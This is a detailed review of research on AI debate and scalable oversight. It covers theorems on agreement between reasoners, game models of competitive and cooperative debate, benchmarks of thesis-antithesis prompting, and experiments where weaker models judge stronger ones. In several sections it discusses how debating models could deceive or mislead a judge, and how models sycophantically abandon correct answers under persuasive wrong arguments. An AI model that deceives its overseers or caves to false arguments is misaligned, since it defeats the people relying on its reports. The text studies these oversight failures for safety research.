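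The paper measures the value of a piece of information by how much it reduces the average squared error of an estimate. Seeing the second coin reduces this error from 1/4 to 0 for somebody who has seen the first, but does not reduce it for somebody who has not. The paper's condition, rectangle substitutes, requires diminishing value both at the start and after any narrowing of the possibilities that the conversation could produce.

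Under this condition, two Bayesians who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing all their information. If the average squared gap between their estimates is at most 4ε, the average squared distance of each estimate from the shared-information estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). If the condition fails by a small amount δ, this bound rises by δ.

The bound is loose. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1 (an average squared error of 0.01), ε has to be one in a billion, which means the two estimates typically differ by only about 0.00006. Their actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that two models in rough agreement are close to the truth.

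Someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether the participants had the same or different information. Two people who saw the same coin can agree as quickly as two who saw different coins.

### Agreement without perfect reasoning

People and models are not perfect Bayesians, and the computation needed to reason like one is often impossible. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a kind of calibration. For example, a doctor and a model might discuss one patient a day and learn the outcome at the end of each day. The model is calibrated in this sense if the outcome happens on 70% of the days when the doctor said 40% and the model replied 70%, and if the outcome rate also matches the model's number for every other pair of numbers. Known algorithms can adjust any model's predictions to meet this condition approximately.

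If both sides are calibrated in this way over a long enough period, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. With ε and δ both set to 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. It falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, if they exchange only the treatment each would choose, and agreement means that each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than their own. On the days when they agree, their final predictions are more accurate overall than either side's first ones.

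That still leaves open whether they have pooled their information. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition under which they do, relative to a chosen class of predictors. The condition is that whenever some predictor using both sides' information beats a constant guess, a predictor using only one side's information also beats it, even if only slightly. If this holds and both sides meet a stronger version of the calibration requirement, their final predictions are about as accurate as the best predictor in the class, although neither side sees the other's data.

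The coins fail this condition because a predictor that sees both is always right, while one that sees a single coin can only guess. The paper also shows that two Bayesians who agree are at least about as accurate as the best linear function of their combined information, whatever their prior. For the coins, the best linear function is the constant 1/2, so the guarantee holds but is useless.

Calibration also limits lying. If a model exaggerated the benefits of one drug, its numbers would not match the outcomes, and the doctor could notice this over time. But this check depends on both sides finding out what happened or training on data with known answers. In scalable oversight, there may be nobody who can supply the right answer, so something else has to make the participants honest.

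### A game model of three kinds of debate

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* models this problem by giving the debaters payoffs. Two debaters start with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. An ideal Bayesian judge sees their initial answers and reasoning, then the messages they exchange, and gives a verdict. The paper measures success by the probability that the verdict is wrong.

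The model compares three sets of payoffs:

| Procedure | What each debater tries to maximise | Equilibrium used to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum debate | The chance that the judge picks its answer | The worst one for the judge |
| Consensus-seeking discussion | The chance that the two debaters' answers agree | The best one for the judge |
| Collaborative debate | The information its messages give about the right answer | The best one for the judge |

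The paper proves that in zero-sum debate, the judge's error is the same as it would be without messages. In consensus-seeking discussion, the debaters filter out their disagreements, and the paper proves that an ideal judge who sees only what is left does no better than one who sees everything. For collaborative debate, it proves that the error is no higher than without messages, and claims that it is strictly lower whenever the messages carry any information. It concludes that collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus-seeking discussion, which is at least as good as zero-sum debate.

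The first proposition treats the debaters' messages as cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver cannot check. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such messages in 1982, using a model with one informed sender and one uninformed receiver. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender may as well send messages at random, and if the messages are random, the receiver is right to ignore them. This is called a babbling equilibrium. The model can also have equilibria in which the sender conveys some information, if the sender's and receiver's interests are similar enough. In zero-sum debate, a debater is rewarded when its own answer wins, whether or not that answer is right.

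### Problems with the ranking

The ranking compares zero-sum debate at its worst with the other two at their best, and the gap between worst and best can be very large. Suppose that Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin that the other cannot see. They report their coins at the same time to a judge, who compares the reports to decide whether the coins match. Alice wins if the judge decides that they match, and Bob wins otherwise. If Bob is honest, Alice has a 1/2 chance of winning whatever she reports, because she does not know what his coin shows. She therefore gains nothing by lying, and neither does Bob if Alice is honest. Honest reporting is thus an equilibrium, and the judge is always right. Reporting at random is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but then the judge is wrong half the time.

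The good equilibrium is fragile because debaters would do equally well by lying and have to report at the same time. If Bob heard Alice's report first, he would know whether the coins matched and could always make the reports differ. Still, scoring zero-sum debate by its best equilibrium would reverse the result for this problem.

Scoring the other two procedures by their worst equilibria would also remove their advantage. If Alice and Bob want only to agree, they can both answer "match" every time, which is wrong half the time. In collaborative debate, a player's payoff for each message is the information it adds about the answer. If Alice speaks first, she gets nothing whether she reports her coin honestly or says something irrelevant, because her coin alone contains no information about whether the coins match. If she says something irrelevant, Bob's coin is uninformative too, so neither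 can gain by changing strategy, and the judge is wrong half the time.

The model also assumes much of what collaborative debate is meant to achieve. Its debaters provide information about the right answer because their payoff rewards them for doing so. In practice, someone would have to know the right answers, at least during training, to reward debaters this way. The paper instead prompts its debaters to cooperate, without giving them the payoff that the proof assumes.

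Even this payoff doesn't guarantee honesty, because a debater that always states the opposite of the truth provides as much information as one that always tells the truth. An ideal judge who knows this strategy can reverse every statement, but a judge who believed the debater would always be wrong.

The claim that any information strictly reduces the error is false. Suppose a judge is 90% sure the answer is yes, and a message will move this to 95% or 85% with equal probability. The message is informative, but the judge answers yes either way. The chance of error is 10% before the message and either 5% or 15% after it, which still averages 10%. The paper's proof includes the cases where a message makes the judge more confident but leaves out those where it makes the judge less confident.

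A message can reduce the judge's error only if it sometimes changes the verdict. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of lowering the judge's confidence from 90% to 30% and otherwise raises it to about 96.7%. The judge answers no in the first case, and the overall error falls from 10% to 6%. The paper's main text uses this correct condition when it says that filtering harms consensus-seeking discussion if the missing disagreements would have changed the verdict.

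The comparison between consensus and collaboration is also weak because it assumes fixed messages and an ideal judge. The proof uses one set of messages for both, removing the disagreements to represent consensus-seeking discussion and keeping them to represent collaborative debate. An ideal judge can ignore any message, so seeing more can never hurt. But debaters with different payoffs would probably send different messages, and a bad argument that a filter would have removed can mislead a real judge. The proposition gives a good reason to keep disagreements on the record for a judge who can evaluate them, but it does not establish that cooperative debaters will produce better disagreements than rivals.

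### What changes when the judge can check claims

If both debaters know the answer and the judge can check nothing, the pessimistic result for zero-sum debate holds at every equilibrium, not only the worst one. Suppose Alice and Bob can both see that the coins match. Every message available to them would also have been available if the coins had not matched, and it would have had the same effect on the judge. Since Alice and Bob care only about winning, they face the same game in both cases. A player's expected payoff in a zero-sum game is the same at every equilibrium, so Alice wins with the same probability whether or not the coins match, and the verdict gives the judge no information about whether they do.

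This argument fails when the truth limits what the debaters can show. In the example of 1,001, if the judge can multiply, babbling is no longer an equilibrium, because a babbling critic could switch to the true factorization and win. If the judge cannot multiply, a true factorization is no more convincing than a false one, and the debate is cheap talk again.

Economists had already studied this difference. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined what happens when interested parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If their interests are opposed enough, one side will disclose what the other leaves out, and even a decision-maker who takes the evidence at face value can reach the decision that full information would support. In 1995 Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi showed that it can be enough for one side to have evidence against any false claim the other makes, even if the rivals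 cannot prove everything they know.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, apply the same assumption to AI debate. In their model, the true state of the world limits which arguments each debater can make. They expect the side that is right to generally have more and better arguments, so a good rule for choosing the winner should usually lead to the right decision.

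This explains much of the apparent conflict between the pessimistic model and the theorems about zero-sum debate. In those theorems, the judge can evaluate a formula, a single step or a final subclaim, and the honest side can steer the debate towards one of these. The pessimistic model has no such check, so its proposition holds for unverifiable claims but not for every debate in which two models have opposed payoffs. According to the paper, its result is compatible with experiments where zero-sum debate helped, which it describes as cases where the debaters reached an informative equilibrium. The ability to check claims is one reason they would reach it.

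What a judge can check in the available time also matters. Even a debate about mathematics can resemble cheap talk if nobody can find the false step in an obfuscated argument. A debate can also resemble cheap talk if it concerns claims about which the judge is systematically wrong.

The quotation rule in the paper's own collaborative procedure shows that the two issues are separate. Debaters support their claims with quotations, which a program checks against the source text. This stops them from inventing quotations whether they are trying to win or to help, although in either case they could still quote selectively.

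### Rivals who partly want the right answer

Competition can also produce information when claims can't be checked, if the rivals commit in advance to how they will respond. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues consider a user who consults several AI models built by companies with different interests. Each company first commits to a rule for how its model responds in any conversation, for example by releasing a model with fixed parameters. The user knows these rules and decides how to use the models.

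In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's goal combines the patient's recovery with a bonus for its sponsor's drug. If there are two drugs and each gets an equal bonus from one model, averaging the models' goals gives both drugs the same bonus, so the average ranks them exactly as the doctor would.

The theorem covers any case where some weighted combination of the models' goals approximately equals the user's goal. If a single perfectly aligned model could have taught the user which action was best, then at every equilibrium of the competition the user does about as well as they would have with that model. Unlike the ranking of the three kinds of debate, this result doesn't depend on picking out a good equilibrium.

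Commitment prevents babbling here. In cheap talk, the receiver would not believe a sender who suddenly started telling the truth. But a company can gain by committing to a more informative model, because it can expect the user to know about the change and respond to it.

But the theorem does not apply to debaters who care only about winning. One wants a yes verdict and the other wants a no, regardless of the truth. No weighted combination of these two goals depends on which answer is right, so none can match the judge's goal. The drug models satisfy the condition because their goals, like the doctor's, depend on what is good for the patient, and only their biases are opposed.

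The theorem still matters to the choice between cooperation and competition, because it shows that rivals can be useful even when none is trustworthy alone. Collina and colleagues cite an earlier result by Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui, who found that fully opposed senders who can commit reveal everything at every equilibrium. That result requires the receiver to have a different best action for every state. A judge who can only answer yes or no therefore does not meet this condition if there are more than two relevant states.

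### Does regret measure accuracy?

*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument against zero-sum debate. In its system, ECON, a coordinator model suggests a strategy, several other models answer without seeing one another's work, and the coordinator combines their answers. Small trained networks adjust settings such as the randomness of each model's output.

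The ECON paper defines an agent's regret as its expected reward at equilibrium minus its expected reward from the strategy it actually uses, summed over T rounds. According to its proof, regret in ECON grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The paper claims that in a debate with constant-sum payoffs, regret grows in proportion to T, so the debaters never learn to play well.

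This measure concerns the agents' rewards, whereas the user of a debate wants the judge to be right. Two debaters who report their coins at random are at an equilibrium and have no regret, but the judge is wrong half the time.

The claim about debate also contradicts the paper's own definition. Suppose two debaters share a payoff of 1 in each round and would each get 0.5 at equilibrium. If one gets only 0.3, the other gets 0.7, so their regrets are 0.2 and −0.2. Because the payoffs always add up to the same amount, the regrets add up to zero whether the judge is always right or always wrong, and they cannot both keep growing in proportion to T.

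The proof reaches its conclusion by switching to a different comparison, in which each debater's move is measured against the best reply to the move the opponent actually made. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the best strategy is to pick each move a third of the time, which earns 0 on average. Somebody who knew the opponent's move could earn 1 every time. The average gap stays at 1 per round even with the best strategy, because it is the value of knowing the opponent's move in advance.

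The proof also assumes that the debaters use no-regret learning, in which a player's average shortfall against the best single strategy it could have used throughout shrinks towards zero. Lechner and colleagues note that two earlier papers had already given debaters efficient strategies of this kind, treating debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. Those papers do not show that the debaters become truthful either, since they assume that the answer at equilibrium is correct.

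The proof also doesn't match the systems that Xie and colleagues compare with ECON. They describe multi-agent debate as a procedure in which models refine one another's proposals to reach a consensus, but the proof gives the models constant-sum payoffs, under which they can't all gain by agreeing.

Low regret would not guarantee right answers in ECON. In the reported settings for two of the three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, 40% of an agent's reward depends on how similar its answer is to the coordinator's final output. The rest depends on how the coordinator rates the agent's performance on the task (40%) and its contribution to the group (20%). If the coordinator makes a mistake without recognising it, an agent can earn a high reward by making the same mistake.

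## Benchmark tests of thesis-antithesis prompting

Thesis-antithesis prompting involves no payoffs, so the evidence for it comes mainly from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The results conflict. Abdali and colleagues, who developed the most detailed version of the method at Microsoft, found that it usually raises accuracy. Other tests found that presenting a model with an objection can lower its accuracy a lot.

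### How the procedure runs

Abdali and colleagues use their cycle of thesis, antithesis and synthesis to generate ideas and to answer questions. For idea generation, the antithesis prompt lists four kinds of defect to look for: the thesis uses terms it does not fully define, leaves out relevant cases, conflicts with cases it should cover, or makes sense only in relation to some other view. A panel of three models then votes on whether the synthesis is valid and whether it is new. The process stops if either vote fails, or after five rounds.

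For a maths problem, the two views are opposing solutions. The model lists the flaws in both, then works through a third solution step by step.

They also vary the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The opposing view is generated at a constant temperature, usually 0.5. The synthesis is generated at either a constant temperature or one that falls each round, for example from 0.70 to 0.52, 0.38, 0.28 and 0.21. The falling schedule is meant to encourage unusual ideas early and refinement later.

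On the benchmarks, Abdali and colleagues left out the panel and ran at most three rounds.

### Three constraints that a false answer can meet

The method also has a formal description, which treats each view as a set of statements. The synthesis must not contradict itself, must keep every statement that the thesis and antithesis share, and must not be fully contained in either of them.

A synthesis can be false even if it is consistent, keeps the common ground and adds something new. Suppose the thesis is that Australia's capital is Sydney and the antithesis is that it is Melbourne. They share the claim that the capital is one of the country's two largest cities. A synthesis in which the two cities alternate as capital each year meets all three criteria, but the capital is Canberra.

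The right answer, Canberra, would break the second constraint because it is not one of the two largest cities. When both sides share a mistake, the constraint requires the synthesis to keep it. Abdali and colleagues also state that the common ground never shrinks from one round to the next. That doesn't follow from the constraints, since the next antithesis can reject a claim that both earlier views accepted, and would have to do so here for the model to reach Canberra.

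### What the panel votes on

The panel votes a synthesis "valid" if it follows the instructions for unifying the two views, and "new" if it adds something to the previous thesis. The panel does not vote on whether the synthesis is true, and Abdali and colleagues say the ideas may not be scientifically correct.

One of their examples compares sizes of infinity. The panel approved both the fourth synthesis, which states that mathematicians must exclude physical measures such as time to keep the comparison rigorous, and the fifth, which states that insights from physical measures can improve mathematical understanding.

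In another example, the thesis is the Keynesian advice that governments should spend more and cut taxes in a recession, and do the opposite in a boom. After four rounds, the synthesis is that government intervention can help but must be balanced against long-term effects, efficiency, private investment, the quality of governance and global factors. Few economists would dispute this, but unlike the thesis, it doesn't give a government a policy to follow. The panel judged the synthesis valid but not new.

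Abdali and colleagues noticed some of these problems. At high temperatures, the opposing view had little to do with the thesis, and the model reconciled the two by qualifying both until the result was consistent but too agreeable. In later rounds, the model also struggled to find meaningful objections and sometimes repeated old ones. They interpret this as a sign that the idea has become comprehensive and stable, but a thesis can also be hard to attack because it has been hedged until it claims very little, as in the Keynesian example.

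### Accuracy compared with self-refine

The strongest baseline in most of the tests is self-refine, a 2023 method in which a model comments on its own answer, without having to argue against it, and then revises it. Three of the four benchmarks contain school-level maths problems. GSM-8k is the original set, GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers, and GSM-hard uses larger numbers. The fourth, MMLU Pro, has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

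The table gives the percentage of right answers, with self-refine first and the dialectical method second:

| Model | GSM-8k | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-hard | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4 → 95.5 | 85.2 → 88.4 | 65.5 → 64.6 | 74.9 → 74.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.3 → 94.0 | 70.9 → 77.0 | 57.4 → 57.4 | 62.7 → 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89.8 → 90.7 | 58.7 → 62.3 | 51.5 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 49.9 |
| Phi-4 | 95.0 → 95.4 | 83.9 → 84.9 | 62.9 → 63.5 | 71.1 → 70.9 |
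| Qwen3-8B | 93.3 → 93.3 | 77.4 → 78.4 | 58.5 → 65.8 | 60.1 → 61.3 |

The dialectical method is ahead in 15 of the 20 comparisons, level in three and behind in two. Its average lead is about 1.8 percentage points. GSM-8k has little room for improvement, since GPT-4o already scores 94.4% when given a few worked examples. Self-refine is not always the best baseline. On MMLU Pro, GPT-4o-mini scores 63.9% when told to reason step by step, which reduces the dialectical method's lead from 4.6 points to 3.4.

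The dialectical scores are slightly inflated because they use whichever of the two temperature schedules did better on each benchmark. The schedules never differ by more than 1.3 points, but that is enough to change some of the close results. For instance, Qwen 2.5-7B scored 89.5% on GSM-8k with the falling temperature, just below its self-refine score. The gains on GSM-Symbolic are more reliable, since all five models scored higher there with the dialectical method than with self-refine under either schedule.

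None of the baselines has the model answer several times independently and take a majority vote, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the opposition. The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026, and a method that corrects their arithmetic errors may do little for models that rarely make them.

Benchmark scores measure whether the method helps a model that has no motive to mislead, since a model gains nothing by getting a benchmark question wrong. A model with such a motive would write the thesis, antithesis and synthesis itself, so it could choose an objection that did not refute its false answer. The scores also don't measure whether the exchange would help a weak judge, who has no answer key and may see only the synthesis. These limits apply to any test that only compares a model's final answers with a key.

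### Opposition or a first chance to reason

Candussio tested the method on factual questions and gave the models the source texts they needed. One set came from HotpotQA, where a typical question is which of two magazines started first. Across five small models, accuracy on this set rose from 48–60% for the thesis to 81–90% for the synthesis.

These gains are much larger than those Abdali and colleagues reported, but the starting accuracy was very low. Each question had two options, so guessing would have been right half the time. For the thesis, the models had to pick an option without writing any reasoning. They could not write out their reasoning until the antithesis, and nearly all the improvement came at that step. Averaged over all the datasets, the antithesis raised accuracy by 18 to 38 points, depending on the model and the prompt. The synthesis then changed it by between -2.6 and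 +2.6 points.

Candussio also compared the method with chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason before it answers. On HotpotQA, a single chain-of-thought prompt did almost as well as all three steps. On WikiHop, where a question can have up to 60 options, the three steps scored 1.9 to 15.6 points higher. The comparison favours the method because it used the best of several versions of the dialectical prompts for each model, but the largest differences suggest that reviewing a first answer helps small models with difficult questions. The results are weaker evidence that opposition helps, because in the antithesis step the model only had to check the thesis and was free to agree with it.

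### When the thesis is already right

Abbasloo required the antithesis to attack every thesis, including the right ones. The test, called SIEV, covered 21 models on GSM8K (the same maths problems as GSM-8k) and MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU Pro with 57 subjects. Every model was less accurate after the synthesis than before it, on both benchmarks. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K, thesis → synthesis | MMLU, thesis → synthesis |
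|---|---|---|
| O3 | 97.1 → 93.6 | 92.2 → 90.3 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 → 82.0 | 92.2 → 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.2 → 89.5 | 85.1 → 58.3 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4 → 56.2 | 88.2 → 50.5 |

The results differ from those of the earlier studies partly because of how many answers were right at the start. If a model starts with 96% of its answers right, an objection can correct at most the other 4%, and losing one in 24 of the right answers would cancel out even a perfect record of corrections. GPT-5-chat lost more than 41% of its right answers on GSM8K. Candussio's models started with about half their answers wrong, so they had many more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose.

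The prompts also differ. For the synthesis, Abbasloo tells the model to "update your answer", which suggests that something was wrong with the thesis. Abdali and colleagues have the model look for defects in both solutions and solve the problem again. The SIEV results therefore measure how models respond to forced opposition, not the best that dialectical prompting can do.

One of Abbasloo's measures rewards bad objections. The "dialectic score" is a model's accuracy after the synthesis multiplied by (0.7 + 0.3 × d), where d is the share of questions on which the antithesis gave a different answer from the thesis. On GSM8K, O3-mini was right 91.6% of the time after the synthesis, but its antithesis differed only 29.4% of the time, so it scored 91.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.294), or about 72. GPT-4 was right 88.3% of the time but scored 84 because its antithesis differed more often. O3-mini's thesis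 was right on 96.1% of the questions, so most of the extra disagreements that could have raised its score would have been wrong.

Having a different model write the antithesis often helped. On GSM8K, it raised GPT-5's accuracy after the synthesis by 5.4 to 14 points, depending on the other model. But even the largest gain only brought GPT-5 back to about 96%, slightly below its accuracy before the antithesis.

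### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models give up right answers on MMLU in *Who Flips?*. They first had each model write an argument for a wrong option. The model then answered the question in a new session. If its answer was right, it read the argument and answered again. They turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before replying.

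Qwen3.5-35B was the most stable model, giving up its correct answer in 17.5% of cases, compared with 23.4% for GPT-5.1 and 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Models switched more often, by 7.1 points on average, when told they had written the argument themselves. This matters for thesis-antithesis prompting because the model does write the objection, although Abbasloo's prompt attributes the antithesis to another agent.

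The rate also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% for questions about moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that maths problems are more stable because their answers are unique and easier to verify. If so, arithmetic benchmarks will tend to make dialectical prompting look safer than it is on contested questions.

Considering the opposite view can also reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. *SWAY* (2026) tests a prompt for questions that contain an assumption by the user. The model considers what the answer would be under the opposite assumption, then what it would answer if it ignored the user's assumption, before giving a final answer. This reduced sycophancy on a set of debatable questions. The prompt challenges the user's view rather than an answer the model has already worked out. Less sycophancy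 does not necessarily mean more accuracy, particularly on questions with no agreed answer.

### Telling good objections from bad ones

Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only arguments for wrong answers. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on their test, even though it could never correct a mistake. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, therefore measured changes toward both right and wrong answers, using 327 questions and objections from 17 sources.

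Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time when it started out right and the objection was wrong, and 84.1% of the time when it started out wrong and the objection was right. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%. Both models kept right answers more often than wrong ones, so Abbasloo and Cheng's description of this as close to unconditional surrender is a little too strong. For Qwen3-8B, the odds of keeping a right answer were about six times the odds of keeping a wrong one. Still, it gave up nearly half of its right answers to wrong objections, even though the prompt told it to judge the objection before answering.

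Extra computation helped only slightly. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B was right 50.0% of the time after an objection. This rose to 50.1% when it reviewed its answer, and to 52.2% with a majority vote over 64 samples.

Training improved results more than prompting alone. Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B to write a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis, and rewarded it for a correct first answer, a correct final answer and a correct ruling on the antithesis. They did not reward the antithesis, so that the model would not learn to write weak objections. The trained model was right 55.9% of the time on the nine benchmarks, and it kept its correct answer against 88.9% of wrong objections in the 327-question test.

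Part of this gain came from the trained model changing its answers less often, even when the objection was right. When the model was wrong and the objection was right, it ended with the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. But it also became more selective about which answers it kept, as the odds of keeping a right answer rose to about nine times the odds of keeping a wrong one.

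The content of the objections also mattered. Training with objections unrelated to the model's answer raised accuracy on the nine benchmarks by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 points for antitheses the model wrote itself. Antitheses from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so a stronger opponent brought no extra benefit.

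## Debate experiments with weaker models as judges

Debate experiments add a weak judge, which the benchmark tests of dialectical prompting lacked, and measure how often its verdict is right. The judge is usually another model, because experimenters can then collect thousands of verdicts cheaply.

Experimenters make the judge weak by hiding a text that the debaters can read, or by choosing a less capable model. A judge without the text can learn what it needs if a debater quotes the right sentence, but a less capable judge may have all the information and still fail to follow the argument. People who supervise a very capable model will often have the same difficulty.

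### Hiding the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave only the debaters a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers and the debate. Each debater had to defend one of the answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per round. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

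In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo played both the debaters and the judge, so only the missing story made the judge weaker. Its accuracy depended on what it received:

| What the judge received | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% |
| The same, plus a consultant | 54% |
| The same, plus a debate | 76% |
| The whole story | 92.5% |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the story. Much of this came from the quotations. The judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and worse with arguments alone. The debaters' arguments mainly made the wrong answer easier to defend. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and extra rounds did not help. The paper warns that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

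Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. For example, one model wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another picked the most convincing one. Across 20 debaters, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because greater skill helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts, because they defended wrong answers better and no opponent replied. This supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can rely on quotations. But the models' developers had trained them to be honest, which may have made them unusually poor at arguing for falsehoods.

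### When nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether these results held for less capable judges. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. Five hid nothing and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and the ninth combined text with images. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

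On the tasks with a hidden text, debate again beat both consultancy and unaided answers, except with Gemma 7B as the judge. Giving the judge the text worked even better. On the tasks with nothing hidden, debate also beat consultancy, though Elasky and colleagues describe these gains as smaller than the earlier ones.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat in this design. The experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. A more useful comparison is with the judge answering alone. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the results were:

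| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Even the result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, because a standard correction for testing two judges doubles its p-value to 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

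Debates may fail partly because the judge reasons poorly. In a review of 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong, 11 of the errors came from the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this information. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is less familiar to models because developers mostly train them to answer questions.

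In some experiments, the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, where it argued unopposed, the judge found the model equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge rejected many more of the model's wrong choices but also somewhat more of its correct ones. Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate when nothing was hidden from the judge. Consultancy was more accurate when the judge lacked the text, since a judge can do well by agreeing with a model that is usually right. However, agreeing doesn't help when the model is wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

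### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues found larger gains using a proposer and a critic, where the critic may agree with the proposer's solution. After the critic takes a position, both debaters make two speeches, and the judge can see everything.

The experimenters used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. A program can check the answers to both. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its own solution, so the experimenters never tell it to argue for an answer it believes is wrong. This makes consultancy harder to beat than in the 2024 experiments.

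The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. It penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. The F1 score for correct solutions is 2A / (2A + M), where A is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted and M is the total number of mistakes it made. For wrong solutions, A is the number of wrong solutions it rejected.

Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 120/160, or 0.75, for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. If it rejected 20 of the 40 wrong solutions, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its macro-F1 to about 0.76.

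Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models:

- by 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged the grid puzzles
- by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged the same puzzles
- by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-122B debated and Qwen3.5-35B judged the code, or 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge

It made no significant difference to the other two pairs, which both worked on code. The change was +1.4 points when gpt-oss-120B debated and gpt-oss-20B judged, and −0.2 points when Qwen3.5-35B debated and the much smaller Qwen3-4B judged.

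Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, while its rate of rejecting correct ones barely changed. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail or an example grid that broke the proposed rule.

The fall of 7.3 to 10.0 points appears to be a share of all verdicts rather than of the verdicts on wrong solutions, so the effect on wrong solutions alone would be larger. For the larger Qwen pair, about 26% of solutions were wrong, and accuracy figures that Elasky later published imply that the share of these the judge accepted fell by about 28 percentage points, or about 7.5% of all verdicts.

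### When the critic helps

The difference in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain which pairs benefited from debate. On code, the debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than the judge in the pair that benefited, and 8.7 and 13.2 points more in the two that did not. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in pairs that did not benefit, so this advantage is not enough for debate to help.

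Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help a judge. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. This was true of the three pairs that benefited. Among the pairs that did not, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

The judge must also check the criticism instead of taking it on trust. To measure this, the researchers reviewed the reasoning behind correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the pairs that benefited, it did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. In the other two pairs, a critic seemed to discourage checking:

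| Judge | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

These judges tended to report the critic's disagreement without finding out whether the critic was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also found that weaker model judges make poor use of debate.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues call the first condition a hypothesis that their data support. In every pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, and two of them worked on the harder task.

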